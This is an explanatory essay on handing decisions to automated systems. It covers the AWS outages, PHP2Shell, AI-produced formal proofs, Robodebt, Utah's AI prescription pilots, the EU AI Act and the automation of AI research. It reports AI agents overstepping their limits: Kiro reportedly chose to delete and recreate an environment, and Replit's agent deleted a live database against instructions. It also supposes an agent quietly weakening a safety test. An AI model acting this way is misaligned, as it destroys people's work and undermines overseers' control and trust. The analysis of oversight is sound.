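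The outage only partly supports the drift argument. AWS describes the DNS automation as crucial, yet after the outage it disabled the Planner and Enactor worldwide until it could fix them. Its engineers could switch off one part of the automation without shutting down the cloud. Customers were more dependent, and those who had not prepared an alternative could only wait. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still reach those copies, although they lagged behind the data in Virginia.

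InfoQ (2025) reported that the outage started a debate among engineers about using several regions or leaving the public cloud. A second region helps only if it does not depend on the first. Redshift, another AWS database, called a function in Virginia to look up user groups, so for about an hour and a half its customers worldwide could not use one common type of login.

### Outages linked to AI agents

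AWS's account of the October outage describes conventional automation and does not mention AI. Most of the evidence about AI agents comes from a smaller incident two months later, when Cost Explorer, a tool that shows AWS customers their spending, stopped working in one region in mainland China.

The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported that the interruption lasted 13 hours. According to The Decoder, these sources said it began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes, and Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment". Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and called this user error, "not AI", in a statement included in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*. AWS also said that AI tools were involved by coincidence and that any developer tool or manual action could have had the same effect,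 according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

Amazon therefore confirms the interruption, its location and the involvement of an AI tool. The claims that the interruption lasted 13 hours and that the agent decided to delete the environment come from unnamed sources, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* presents both as reports rather than established facts.

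The two explanations are compatible. If Kiro did choose to delete the environment, it could do so only because someone had given it too much access. Amazon is right that a person with the same access could have done the same damage. But an agent, unlike a conventional tool, chooses its own steps, so broad permissions expose a company to actions that no engineer has considered.

The Financial Times article *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December* reports that, according to Amazon, Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but this engineer had broader permissions than expected. Employees told the newspaper that AI tools had the same permissions as their operators. They also described a second incident, involving another Amazon agent, and said that in both cases the engineers made changes without the approval from a second person that Amazon normally requires. Amazon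 said the second incident did not affect any customer-facing AWS service.

In a later report, *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, several engineers said their units were dealing with a higher number of urgent incidents each day because of job cuts. When a company cuts staff and adopts AI agents at about the same time, a rise in incidents does not show which change caused it.

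Replit, whose AI agent writes and runs software, accepted more of the blame for an earlier case. In July 2025 the agent deleted a customer's live database despite instructions to make no changes. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and said the company would separate test databases from live ones. Companies commonly use both this separation and a second person's approval to limit damage by human programmers.

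### The PHP emergency of October 2026

About 70% of websites use the programming language PHP. On 21 October 2026 its developers released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run programs on a server without logging in. AI helped find them, but parts of the problem were already known. Mihail Kirov, an engineer, had reported two faults in the same code in a 2024 audit and had classified one as a crash (Kirov, *We can now find flaws faster than anyone can fix them*, Tolmo). *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) explains that the bugs found in 2024 went unfixed because nobody could use them in an attack.

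By 2026 that was no longer true. According to Tolmo, three teams independently developed working attacks within six weeks. One of them, at the security firm Calif, succeeded in early August with the help of an OpenAI model. Kirov attributes this to the same code having become much easier to examine.

Repairing it was slower. Pearlman (2026) reports in *PHP2Shell* that a small group worked in secret for about ten weeks on a fix that altered around 200 files and added more than 10,000 lines. The news leaked the day before the release. The flaws' reference numbers appeared on forums with an exaggerated severity score, and Calif accidentally published a video of its demonstration.

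*Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reports that security agencies told organisations to install the fixes at once or take their systems offline. Government agencies and media companies were among those that shut down services or put sites into maintenance mode. Popular AI's *PHP2Shell* (2026) points out that this downtime was a precaution and does not show that attackers had broken in. Partial workarounds circulated, but a PHP developer quoted in Tsai's *PHP2Shell* (2026) insisted that only updating would solve the problem.

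According to Constantin's *PHP2Shell* (2026), OpenAI said that AI had found the flaws before attackers did. But InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the fixes came out, and Arghire's *PHP2Shell Patches Land as First Exploitation Attempts Hit Sensors* (2026) reports that several other security companies also saw early attempts. OpenAI's claim and these reports could both be true, since Calif had a working attack in August.

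Whittaker wrote on 30 October that the world had largely averted a wave of mass hacks. Five days later, *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) described the attack in its headline as ravaging servers. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Limited damage would not settle that question, because the shutdowns and hurried updates were meant to limit the damage.

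### Defence at machine speed

A published fix helps attackers as well as defenders, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. AI can help attackers make that comparison and develop an attack faster. Suppose a company spends 47 hours testing and approving an update and one hour installing it. If attackers need a week to develop an attack, the company has five days to spare. If they need six hours, its servers are exposed to the attack for 42 hours. The company could fix the flaw before the attack was ready by installing the update immediately, without approval.

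Companies defending their servers face pressure to let software act without human checks, even if everyone agrees that those checks are useful. Stock exchanges can halt trading for all participants at once, but a company cannot make attackers wait, so its software may have to isolate a server before anyone has read the alert.

Automatic defence can also cause outages. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty automatic update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. An attacker who knows how a defence works could trigger it, for example to make a company disconnect its own servers.

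Companies can reduce these risks by deciding in advance which actions software may take alone. For example, software could be allowed to block a suspicious connection for ten minutes, which is easy to reverse, but need a person's approval to delete a database. Companies can also send an update to 1% of servers first and extend it to the rest only if those servers keep working. AWS is adding a similar limit on how much capacity its load balancers can remove when health checks fail.

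Removing human approval would have solved only part of the PHP problem. InfoQ reports that operators spent the day of the release finding out whether they used PHP, where to get the update and how to confirm that it had installed. An accurate list of their software would have saved them time without giving a machine new authority. Sandle (2026) concludes in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox* that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. If so, AI may be more useful for writing and testing repairs than for approving them.

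### Proving what software cannot do

AI can also make software easier to trust. Programmers usually check a program by running it on examples, which doesn't show what it will do with untested inputs. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a program has a stated property for every input the proof covers.

Suppose a program retrieves an item from a list of 100 by its number. A tester might try items 1, 50 and 100. A proof is instead based on the program's instructions. If an earlier line rejects every number below 1 or above 100, the program cannot reach outside the list, whatever number it receives. A real proof has a great many steps like this. It also needs an exact statement of the property being proved, called a specification, and a mathematical model of the computer.

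People used to do most of the work of proving software correct by hand. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of code. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) argued that AI would make such proofs much cheaper. He added that it hardly matters if a language model sometimes writes nonsense, because a small program called a proof checker examines every step and rejects any invalid proof, and the model then tries again.

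A checked proof lets people rely on a result without following the reasoning or trusting the AI that produced it, so they avoid Rosenberg's choice between redoing a program's work and trusting it blindly. This seriously challenges premise 3 of the drift argument, that people lose the ability to judge a system as it grows more complex.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports the largest demonstration so far. Anthropic and a company called Theorem used Anthropic's Claude model to prove security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of reusable code. The libraries were already part of OSS-Fuzz, a Google project for fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to look for failures. Each fuzz test includes a short program that calls the library and defines what counts as a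 failure. Claude had to prove that this program could never fail.

Claude produced no-crash proofs for 239 fuzz-test programs in a few weeks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). The proofs rule out crashes, memory errors and failed internal checks for any input under 64 megabytes. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so testing could not cover them all. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026).

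OpenNET puts the proofs at about 180 million lines. One person would need 167 years to read them at five seconds a line, six hours a day and 250 days a year. *Pre-QED* (2026), which examines the project's method, says the proofs need essentially no manual review. But people do have to review what the proofs depend on, including the test programs and the model of the computer.

### What a proof leaves unchecked

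| What the proofs cover | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|
| The calls that each test program makes | Another program uses the library differently |
| Inputs under 64 MB | A larger input causes a crash |
| Programs that do one thing at a time | Two processes interfere with each other |
| A model of Linux on a RISC-V processor | The real machine behaves differently from the model |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed checks | The program runs smoothly and gives a wrong answer |

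Some of these gaps are getting smaller. RISC-V processors are much less common than x86 processors, which are used in most servers and many PCs. But *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, October 2026) reports a proof covering the complete behaviour of a program on x86. Some tests also check for more than crashes, for example by confirming that a file is unchanged after being compressed and decompressed. However, *Pre-QED* expresses doubt that fuzz tests are a good basis for verification, since they were written for a different purpose.

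Wrong answers are harder to catch than crashes. A payroll program could be proven never to crash and still pay everyone twice. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that logic bugs break rules about the software's intended behavior, which developers may never have written down. These bugs rarely cause the kinds of failures that automated tools detect.

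The PHP flaws are a more promising case. Kirov had recorded one of the 2024 faults as a crash, so nobody could have proved that code crash-free without first fixing the fault. The maintainers would not have had to guess whether an attacker could use it. Galois' *You Can’t Patch Your Way Out of This* argues more generally that cheap verification could free defenders from racing to patch each new flaw. However, PHP is large and complicated to verify, and many websites run old versions.

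A proof that a program cannot crash would not have prevented the AWS outage, because none of the steps that emptied the DNS record required a crash. The fault also arose between two Enactors, while Anthropic's proofs cover single-threaded programs. Other formal methods can find such faults. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes an Anthropic engineer who had Claude write a formal model of some software and received 16 proposed changes to fix bugs, including timing errors between processes. Amazon's engineers had used such methods since 2011, including on DynamoDB, but these methods can only check the parts of a system that someone has modelled.

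Tolmach and Klaus argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the hard part becomes specifying and modelling the right things. For the AWS system, one useful rule would have been that DynamoDB's main address must always lead to at least one working load balancer. The rule is easy to understand, and software could enforce it before every change without proving anything else. AWS has said it will add protections against applying incorrect DNS plans. Its engineers had designed the system to survive many kinds of failure, but they would have had to think of this one before a proof or automatic check could rule it out.

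## Public decisions: Australia's Robodebt and Utah's AI prescriptions

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. From 2015 to 2019, it used an inaccurate and unlawful calculation to tell people they owed the government money. Mortgage Business reports that the scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. The program was far simpler than AWS's systems, and anyone who could do long division could have checked its calculations.

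### How averaging produced false debts

The fullest account of Robodebt is the *Report* (2023) of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes. Recipients' benefits depended on their earnings each fortnight, which they reported to the Department of Human Services. The tax office held a record of each person's annual earnings. When the two records disagreed, the department's software could spread the annual total evenly over 26 fortnights and use the result to recalculate the benefit.

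Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 on benefits, earning nothing. Their annual income is A$26,000, so averaging shows

26,000 ÷ 26 = A$1,000

in every fortnight. Suppose also that the full benefit is A$550 a fortnight, and that it falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$150. (The real rules were more complicated.) An income of A$1,000 would reduce the benefit by

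0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$425.

Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of 13 × A$425 = A$5,525 out of the A$7,150 the person received, even though they owe nothing.

A second person, who earned A$1,000 in all 26 fortnights but claimed the full benefit for 13 of them by reporting no earnings, really does owe A$5,525. Yet the tax office has the same figure for both people, A$26,000. To tell which of them was honest, even a better program or a cleverer official would need their payslips.

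Averaging is accurate only for people with steady earnings. Peter Whiteford, a social policy professor who studied the method for the Commission, explained in Austaxpolicy that people without standard full-time hours were unlikely to have steady earnings. Averaging worked particularly badly for students, because the Australian academic year straddles two tax years.

### Fewer checks and more letters

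Averaging predates the software. According to BTW Media, earlier compliance work also used tax data to find mismatches, and the scheme's first version, in 2015, was manual. The important change came in 2016 with a version called the Online Compliance Intervention, which required recipients to enter their past pay online or get records from employers, some of whom they had left years before. If they did not, the system could use the average.

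In this phase there was "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts", according to the Commission's report (quoted in AIhub, 2023). At the peak in 2017, the department was sending 20,000 notices a week, according to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*.

Checking all 20,000 cases a week would have required a large staff, but it would have paid for itself if the debts had been real. If obtaining and reading the payslips took two hours a case, the work would have taken 40,000 hours a week, or the time of about 1,300 reviewers. The unlawful debts averaged roughly A$4,000 a person, far more than the cost of two hours of an official's time. The department had too few reviewers for its letters partly because it had chosen to send so many.

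Later versions of the scheme involved staff more but still used averaging. An official who checks the division but never asks for a payslip will approve the false debt in the example above.

### Warnings and repayment

The government had legal advice against averaging in 2014, before the scheme began. Whiteford warned about the method in 2017, and told ANU Reporter that his reaction at the time was "they can't possibly have done that". Several oversight agencies held inquiries, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal repeatedly ruled against debts based on averaging, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*.

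The tribunal had therefore found the kind of repeated fault that checking a sample of decisions is supposed to reveal. But each ruling settled only one person's debt, and the tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions on social security, so other recipients and their lawyers could not easily use them. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended publishing the significant decisions and ensuring that senior officials saw them. It also recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear route to a review, and that agencies publish their rules and algorithms for independent experts to examine. Finally, it recommended that the government consider giving a body the power to audit such systems.

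In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and it soon conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful. It later cancelled the debts and agreed to repay about A$750 million that it had collected. Group members in a class action received about A$112 million more in 2022. The Federal Court approved another A$475 million in compensation on 23 June 2026, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The New Daily (2026) reports that about 125,000 registered claimants will share this sum, and that the scheme has cost the government more than A$2.4 billion. The scheme's planners had hoped it would save A$1.5 billion. The Commission also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices, a harm that money could not repair.

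Robodebt is poor evidence for the drift argument. The system raised more debts than people did for each hour of staff time, but it did not make better decisions. It also did not outgrow human understanding. iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* quotes the Commission's description of the software as a set of business rules that could not depart from predefined actions. Nobody depended on the system, since Australia went on paying benefits after averaging stopped.

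Ministers and senior officials could have stopped the scheme at any time. It was the recipients who lost control, which is closer to Kaczynski's other scenario, control by a tiny elite. Cutting staff review caused much of the harm, but many people outside the department understood the fault and had no power to correct it. If the system had been less transparent, even proving the fault existed would have been harder for them.

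### Utah's staged approach

Utah is introducing automated prescriptions in the opposite order, with every decision reviewed at first and fewer as the evidence accumulates. In October 2026 a company called Nolla Health began a pilot in which an AI can issue a patient's first prescription for acne. Adults answer a questionnaire and scan their faces with a phone. The AI handles only drugs that go on the skin, and KSL's *Utah pilot lets artificial intelligence prescribe acne treatments* reports that it must refer anything else to a clinician. ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) describes three stages:

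| Stage | Patients | What physicians review |
|---|---|---|
| 1, at least four weeks | The first 100 | Two physicians must approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2, at least eight weeks | Up to 500 | One physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| 3 | Later patients | A 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or a referral |

To move to the next stage, Nolla must show 95% agreement with physicians and no serious adverse events, and get the state's written approval.

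The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lasts 12 months. It relaxes certain rules only for the uses in Nolla's proposal, and states that this is not an endorsement. Nolla may not use its terms of service to escape liability for harm the AI causes. This is delegation in the strict sense, because the class of decisions is narrow and the permission expires unless someone renews it. Nolla also has to show that its machine is good enough, whereas Robodebt made recipients disprove the machine's answer.

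### What the stages can detect

The first stage should expose common mistakes. An error that the AI makes with 3% of patients has a 95% chance of appearing at least once among the first 100. The agreement target is also fairly demanding, because a system that physicians would agree with 90% of the time in the long run has only about a 6% chance of reaching 95 out of 100.

Rare harms are harder to detect. Even if 600 patients pass through the first two stages without a serious adverse event, the true rate could plausibly be as high as one in 200. In the third stage, by the same reasoning as for the 1% sample earlier, nearly 30 errors would have to occur for reviewers to have a 95% chance of seeing one. The rule that a physician reviews every side effect helps a great deal, but only if patients report them. A patient whose cream doesn't work may cancel the subscription instead of reporting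 the problem.

Errors that affect only a small group of patients are also easy to miss. Software that analyses skin images has often done worse on very dark skin. If 2% of patients have very dark skin, the first stage will include about two of them and the second about ten. The overall agreement rate could stay above 95% even if the AI were wrong about all 12.

Physicians may also agree with the AI because both have the same incomplete information. A physician who sees only the questionnaire and photographs cannot notice what they leave out, just as a Robodebt official who had only a person's annual income could not work out their fortnightly income. Physicians who see the AI's answer first may also be inclined to accept it. Nolla could reduce this second problem by having physicians write their own prescriptions for some patients before they see the AI's.

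An earlier Utah pilot would meet or miss a 95% agreement target depending on how agreement is counted. Since January 2026, a company called Doctronic has used AI to renew existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. In the first five months, the company's physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the request, and in 97% of cases at least one of them approved the renewal.

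Physicians thought the AI was too cautious in 31% of the cases in which it declined to renew a prescription. Doctronic's co-founder said the company could tune the system to approve more. That may well be right, but the tuned system would differ somewhat from the one the physicians assessed. The state has started an independent review.

The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents after about three months. It also acknowledged that outside testers had found weaknesses someone could exploit, and that there was no robust evidence of benefits yet. Prescription renewals carry some risks that acne creams mostly avoid. The Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* mentions drugs whose doses need frequent adjustment and patients whose condition can change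 quickly.

The state's medical licensing board learned of the Doctronic programme from the news. Eleven members then asked for a halt, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), which adds that the five AI specialists overseeing the programme included no doctors. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) noted that a physician was still reviewing every refill and called each agreement "a controlled test". That description is only partly convincing, because comparing an AI's decisions with physicians' opinions does not show whether its patients do as well as patients who see a doctor. The state did respond to the complaint by setting up a working group with the board, and board members helped to develop the acne pilot.

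*Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that Utah has approved three new pilots that could eventually provide care plans and medication without human review. A good record with acne creams would be little evidence that these pilots are safe, so each new class of decisions needs to be tested on its own first hundred patients.

### AI ministers and government agents

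Some governments describe their use of AI in grander terms. In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented Diella, an AI "minister" which he said would make public procurement free of corruption. Diella had started that year as an assistant that helped people obtain official documents on the government's website. A presidential decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister, so a human politician kept legal authority.

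Rama said that decisions on public tenders would pass to Diella step by step. But "deciding a tender" covers several jobs, including writing the requirements, checking that bids are complete, scoring them and awarding the contract. Software that writes the requirements can effectively choose the winner, while software that only checks for missing documents has little power. Reuters noted at the time that the government had given no details of human oversight or of how it would stop people from manipulating the system. In December 2025 prosecutors had the heads of the agency that built Diella placed under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, an AI cannot remove corruption from procurement if corrupt officials can still set its criteria.

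In April 2026 the United Arab Emirates announced a larger programme, in which AI agents would run half of its government's sectors, services and operations within two years. It had earlier said that a "National AI System" would join the cabinet in January 2026, though only as an adviser.

A target of "half" doesn't show how much authority the government is giving away, because an agent that fills in a renewal form and an agent that refuses a visa could each count as one automated service. The amount depends on whether the AI can refuse somebody, whether the refusal takes effect before a person looks at it, and who can reverse it. Neither Albania nor the Emirates explained these details in its announcement, and on the evidence so far, neither announcement amounts to a handover.

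### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including AI that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for benefits. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. For certain systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations using high-risk AI to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

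The duty was due to take effect in August 2026. In May 2026 EU legislators agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The deadline for systems that public authorities already use by then is generally August 2030.

Article 14 might not apply to another Robodebt. The Act's introductory text excludes software that only follows rules written by people from the definition of AI, and dividing income by 26 is such a rule. Australia's Royal Commission addressed its recommendations to automated decisions in general. That is a better boundary for a law meant to protect the people affected, because a wrong income figure matters to them whatever kind of program produced it.

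### Ben Green's objection and the replies

Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, examined 41 policies of this kind in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) and argued that they often fail. The evidence suggests that people cannot do what the policies require, because they are bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong and often override it when it is right. The policies also make matters worse by giving a false sense of security. An agency can adopt a doubtful algorithm on the grounds that a person will check it, then blame that person when something goes wrong.

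Under Green's proposal, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that the planned oversight works. The public would then have a chance to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it. Green did not conclude that agencies should remove the person overseeing the algorithm.

People sometimes do better than Green's first criticism implies. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) studied child welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had other information about the families, whereas Robodebt's officials lacked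 such information unless somebody sent them a payslip. Experiments in which volunteers judge strangers from a few lines of data may therefore underestimate experienced staff, though a study of one county can't show by how much.

Johann Laux offered a different reply in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). Laux accepted that overseers may be incompetent or have the wrong incentives, and argued that institutions should be designed on that assumption, for example by requiring overseers to justify their decisions, limiting their terms and having other people check their work. This approach is compatible with Article 14, which requires that oversight be possible but sets no minimum time per case or share of errors that overseers must catch.

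Green's proposal is the more demanding one and, judging by Robodebt, he is right that a reviewer at the end of the process cannot rescue a bad policy. But approval in advance can fail too, so the people who approve a system need to see the evidence against it. Robodebt went through the government's budget process, and the Commission later recommended that ministers receive a proposal together with legal advice on whether it needs new legislation.

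Agencies could at least test whether their overseers notice errors. Airports test baggage screeners by adding images of weapons to X-rays of real bags and recording how many the screeners spot. A benefits office could put 100 false debts into its reviewers' queue without sending any to the public. If the reviewers approved 60 of them, the office would know its human oversight was not working before a claimant had to prove it.

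## AI research and mathematics: results produced faster than people can read them

A benefits office can test its reviewers by planting debts it knows are false. Research usually can't be checked this way, because its purpose is to find out things nobody knows yet. AI companies have nevertheless given AI agents a growing share of their own research. In November 2026, mathematicians received a proof of one of their most famous open problems, but it was far too long for anyone to read.

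### How far AI companies have automated their own work

In January 2026, Anthropic told Fortune that AI wrote 70% to 90% of the company's code. This share is a loose measure of automation, because a person may still have decided what the code should do and checked the result.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, also covers experiments and how researchers spend their time. OpenAI estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46% of the tasks they received that would have taken a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success depended heavily on the type of work. According to Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model for its users.

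These figures cover only tasks that researchers chose to hand over, and the length of each task is an estimate of how long a person would have needed. Researchers probably keep work they expect an agent to do badly, so agents could not necessarily do 46% of OpenAI's research. But if researchers hand over harder tasks as the agents improve, the rise since March understates the improvement.

An agent that fails about half the time still saves work if someone can identify the failures. Suppose 100 tasks would each take a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour. If the agent fails 54 of the tasks, people spend 50 hours checking and 162 hours redoing the failures, for a total of 212 hours instead of 300. If the agent succeeds 90% of the time, they work only 80 hours, 50 of them on checking. Skipping the checks would then save more time than eliminating the remaining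 failures. As agents improve, checking them makes up a larger share of the remaining human work, and skipping it becomes more tempting.

### When AI helps build its successor

AI that helps build its successor is a special case of a system outgrowing its managers, because its output includes the next system they have to manage. Knight Capital's trading system, by contrast, lost money faster than its staff could understand why, but it did not design its replacement.

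Managers' knowledge therefore goes out of date sooner. Suppose evaluators need three months to get to know a new model. If one arrives every year, they have nine months with a model they understand. If AI research shortens the interval to two months, the company replaces every model before they understand it. Mistakes can also carry over from one model to the next. An agent that writes a faulty test for its successor may teach the successor to pass it, and the company may then ask that successor to check the next round of work.

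Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*, a preprint, argues that this process could feed on itself. If C is an AI's ability to do AI research, and it improves at a rate proportional to its current level, then

dC/dt = kC, which gives C(t) = C₀e^(kt).

Lermen describes exponential growth as the result even under conservative assumptions, but the proportional rate is itself a strong assumption. If discoveries become harder to find, so that the rate grows only with √C, the solution is

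C(t) = (√C₀ + kt/2)².

If C₀ = 1 and k = 1 per year, ability after ten years is about 22,000 in the first case and 36 in the second. Lermen acknowledges that slow experiments, limited data, scarce hardware or diminishing returns could break the exponential pattern. Nobody has measured which equation is more accurate.

The preprint's argument about alignment does not depend on the equation. Capabilities research has scores that an agent can try to raise, such as the share of programming problems a model solves. Honesty and willingness to accept correction are much harder to define and score. Automation may therefore speed up capabilities research more than safety research, although Anthropic has already run agents on an open problem in alignment. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has warned about the dangers of accelerating AI research and said he hopes the industry slows down (Kahn,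 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

### How much people would have to read

Lermen also estimates how much text automated researchers would produce. Suppose a company runs 10,000 agents, each writing 1,000 tokens a second. (A token is a word or part of a word.) In a day they write

10,000 × 1,000 × 86,400 ≈ 10¹² tokens.

A thousand people who read 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week can get through an average of

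1,000 × 250 × 60 × 40 ÷ 7 ≈ 86 million words a day.

If each token counts as a word, the agents write about 10,000 times as much as the people can read. Lermen assumes that the number of agents will grow in step with the world's AI computing capacity, which has been doubling every seven months. At that rate, the ratio would pass a million to one in four years.

The starting figures could easily be too high. The writing speed comes from a test of one model on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and the estimate assumes that whenever one agent waits for an experiment, another uses the computing power. If the company had only 1,000 agents, writing 100 tokens a second and busy a tenth of the time, they would produce a thousandth as much text, which is still ten times what the readers can manage. At Lermen's growth rate, each tenfold overestimate in the starting figures delays the projected date by just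 under two years.

A more important assumption is that overseeing agents means reading everything they write. The head of a human laboratory does not read every notebook, and much of what an agent writes is rough working that affects nothing. The overseers need to check the consequential decisions, such as launching a large experiment or changing code that others use. Suppose each of the 10,000 agents makes one such decision an hour, and a person needs ten minutes to check it. Checking all 240,000 decisions made in a day would take 40,000 hours. The 1,000 people have about 5,700 hours a day between them, so the gap is about 7 to 1 instead of 10,000 to 1.

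A company could close a gap of that size by hiring more reviewers or running fewer agents. But the smaller figure is accurate only if someone has picked out the right decisions and a reviewer can understand each one in ten minutes. If an agent weakens a safety test as part of a routine-looking change, the change may never reach a reviewer. The preprint makes a persuasive case that people cannot read everything, but whether they can still manage the research depends on how well the company selects what they review, which the token count does not measure.

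### The Riemann hypothesis: a proof nobody had read

Proof checkers work for mathematics as well as for software. In 1859, Bernhard Riemann formulated the Riemann hypothesis about the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Under the hypothesis, every point where the function equals zero lies on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. If true, this gives the best possible limit on how much the number of primes up to a given size can differ from its expected value.

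On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with Claude. He released it without a paper, as code in Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) explains that a prose draft had run past 250,000 pages and that Alpöge chose not to publish it. *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026) puts the length of the code at 17.4 million lines. At the five seconds a line assumed earlier for the software proofs, one person would need 16 years to read it.

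*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. If earlier lines of a proof establish that every multiple of 4 is even and that 12 is a multiple of 4, Lean's proof checker, called the kernel, accepts that 12 is even. When the kernel accepts the last line, the theorem follows from the axioms.

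Checking was quick. One independent checker went through the full proof in under 28 minutes, according to Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's main library of mathematics.)

Understanding the proof took longer. Alpöge admitted to not mastering large parts of the argument, and Maier wrote three days after the release that nobody could explain it from end to end. Mathematicians want an explanation because they hope to use the ideas on other problems, and a certificate of correctness establishes only the one theorem. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that Terence Tao compared three results announced that day by how "digested"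 they were and ranked this one the least digested.

Volunteers tried to shorten the proof by automatically deleting code that the final theorem did not use. Jay reports that this could remove only about 8%, and that the trimmed version never compiled. Then Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also using Claude, rewrote the whole proof. On 25 November they released a version of about 76,000 lines, which was more than 99.5% shorter, and a more readable version of about 300,000 lines. Reading the shorter version at the same pace would take 18 working days, though following the argument would take far longer.

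The rewrite bears on premise 3 of the drift argument, that systems grow too complex for people to judge. Most of the original proof's length came from how Claude and Alpöge first found it, and the theorem did not require that length. Weizenbaum's patched-together programs stayed incomprehensible partly because any large change was likely to break them, whereas Sernau's team could change everything because the checker would reject the new version if they made a mistake. Even so, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page guide written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses it does not prove outright.

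### What a person still has to check

Even after a proof checker confirms that a proof establishes the statement in the code, a person has to check that the statement means what people think it means.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can differ from the theorem it is meant to express. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Buzzard gives a two-line version in Lean that looks right but is false, because it also allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts the statement as meaningful, though nobody could prove it. A mistake that made a statement too easy to prove would be more dangerous, because the proof would succeed.

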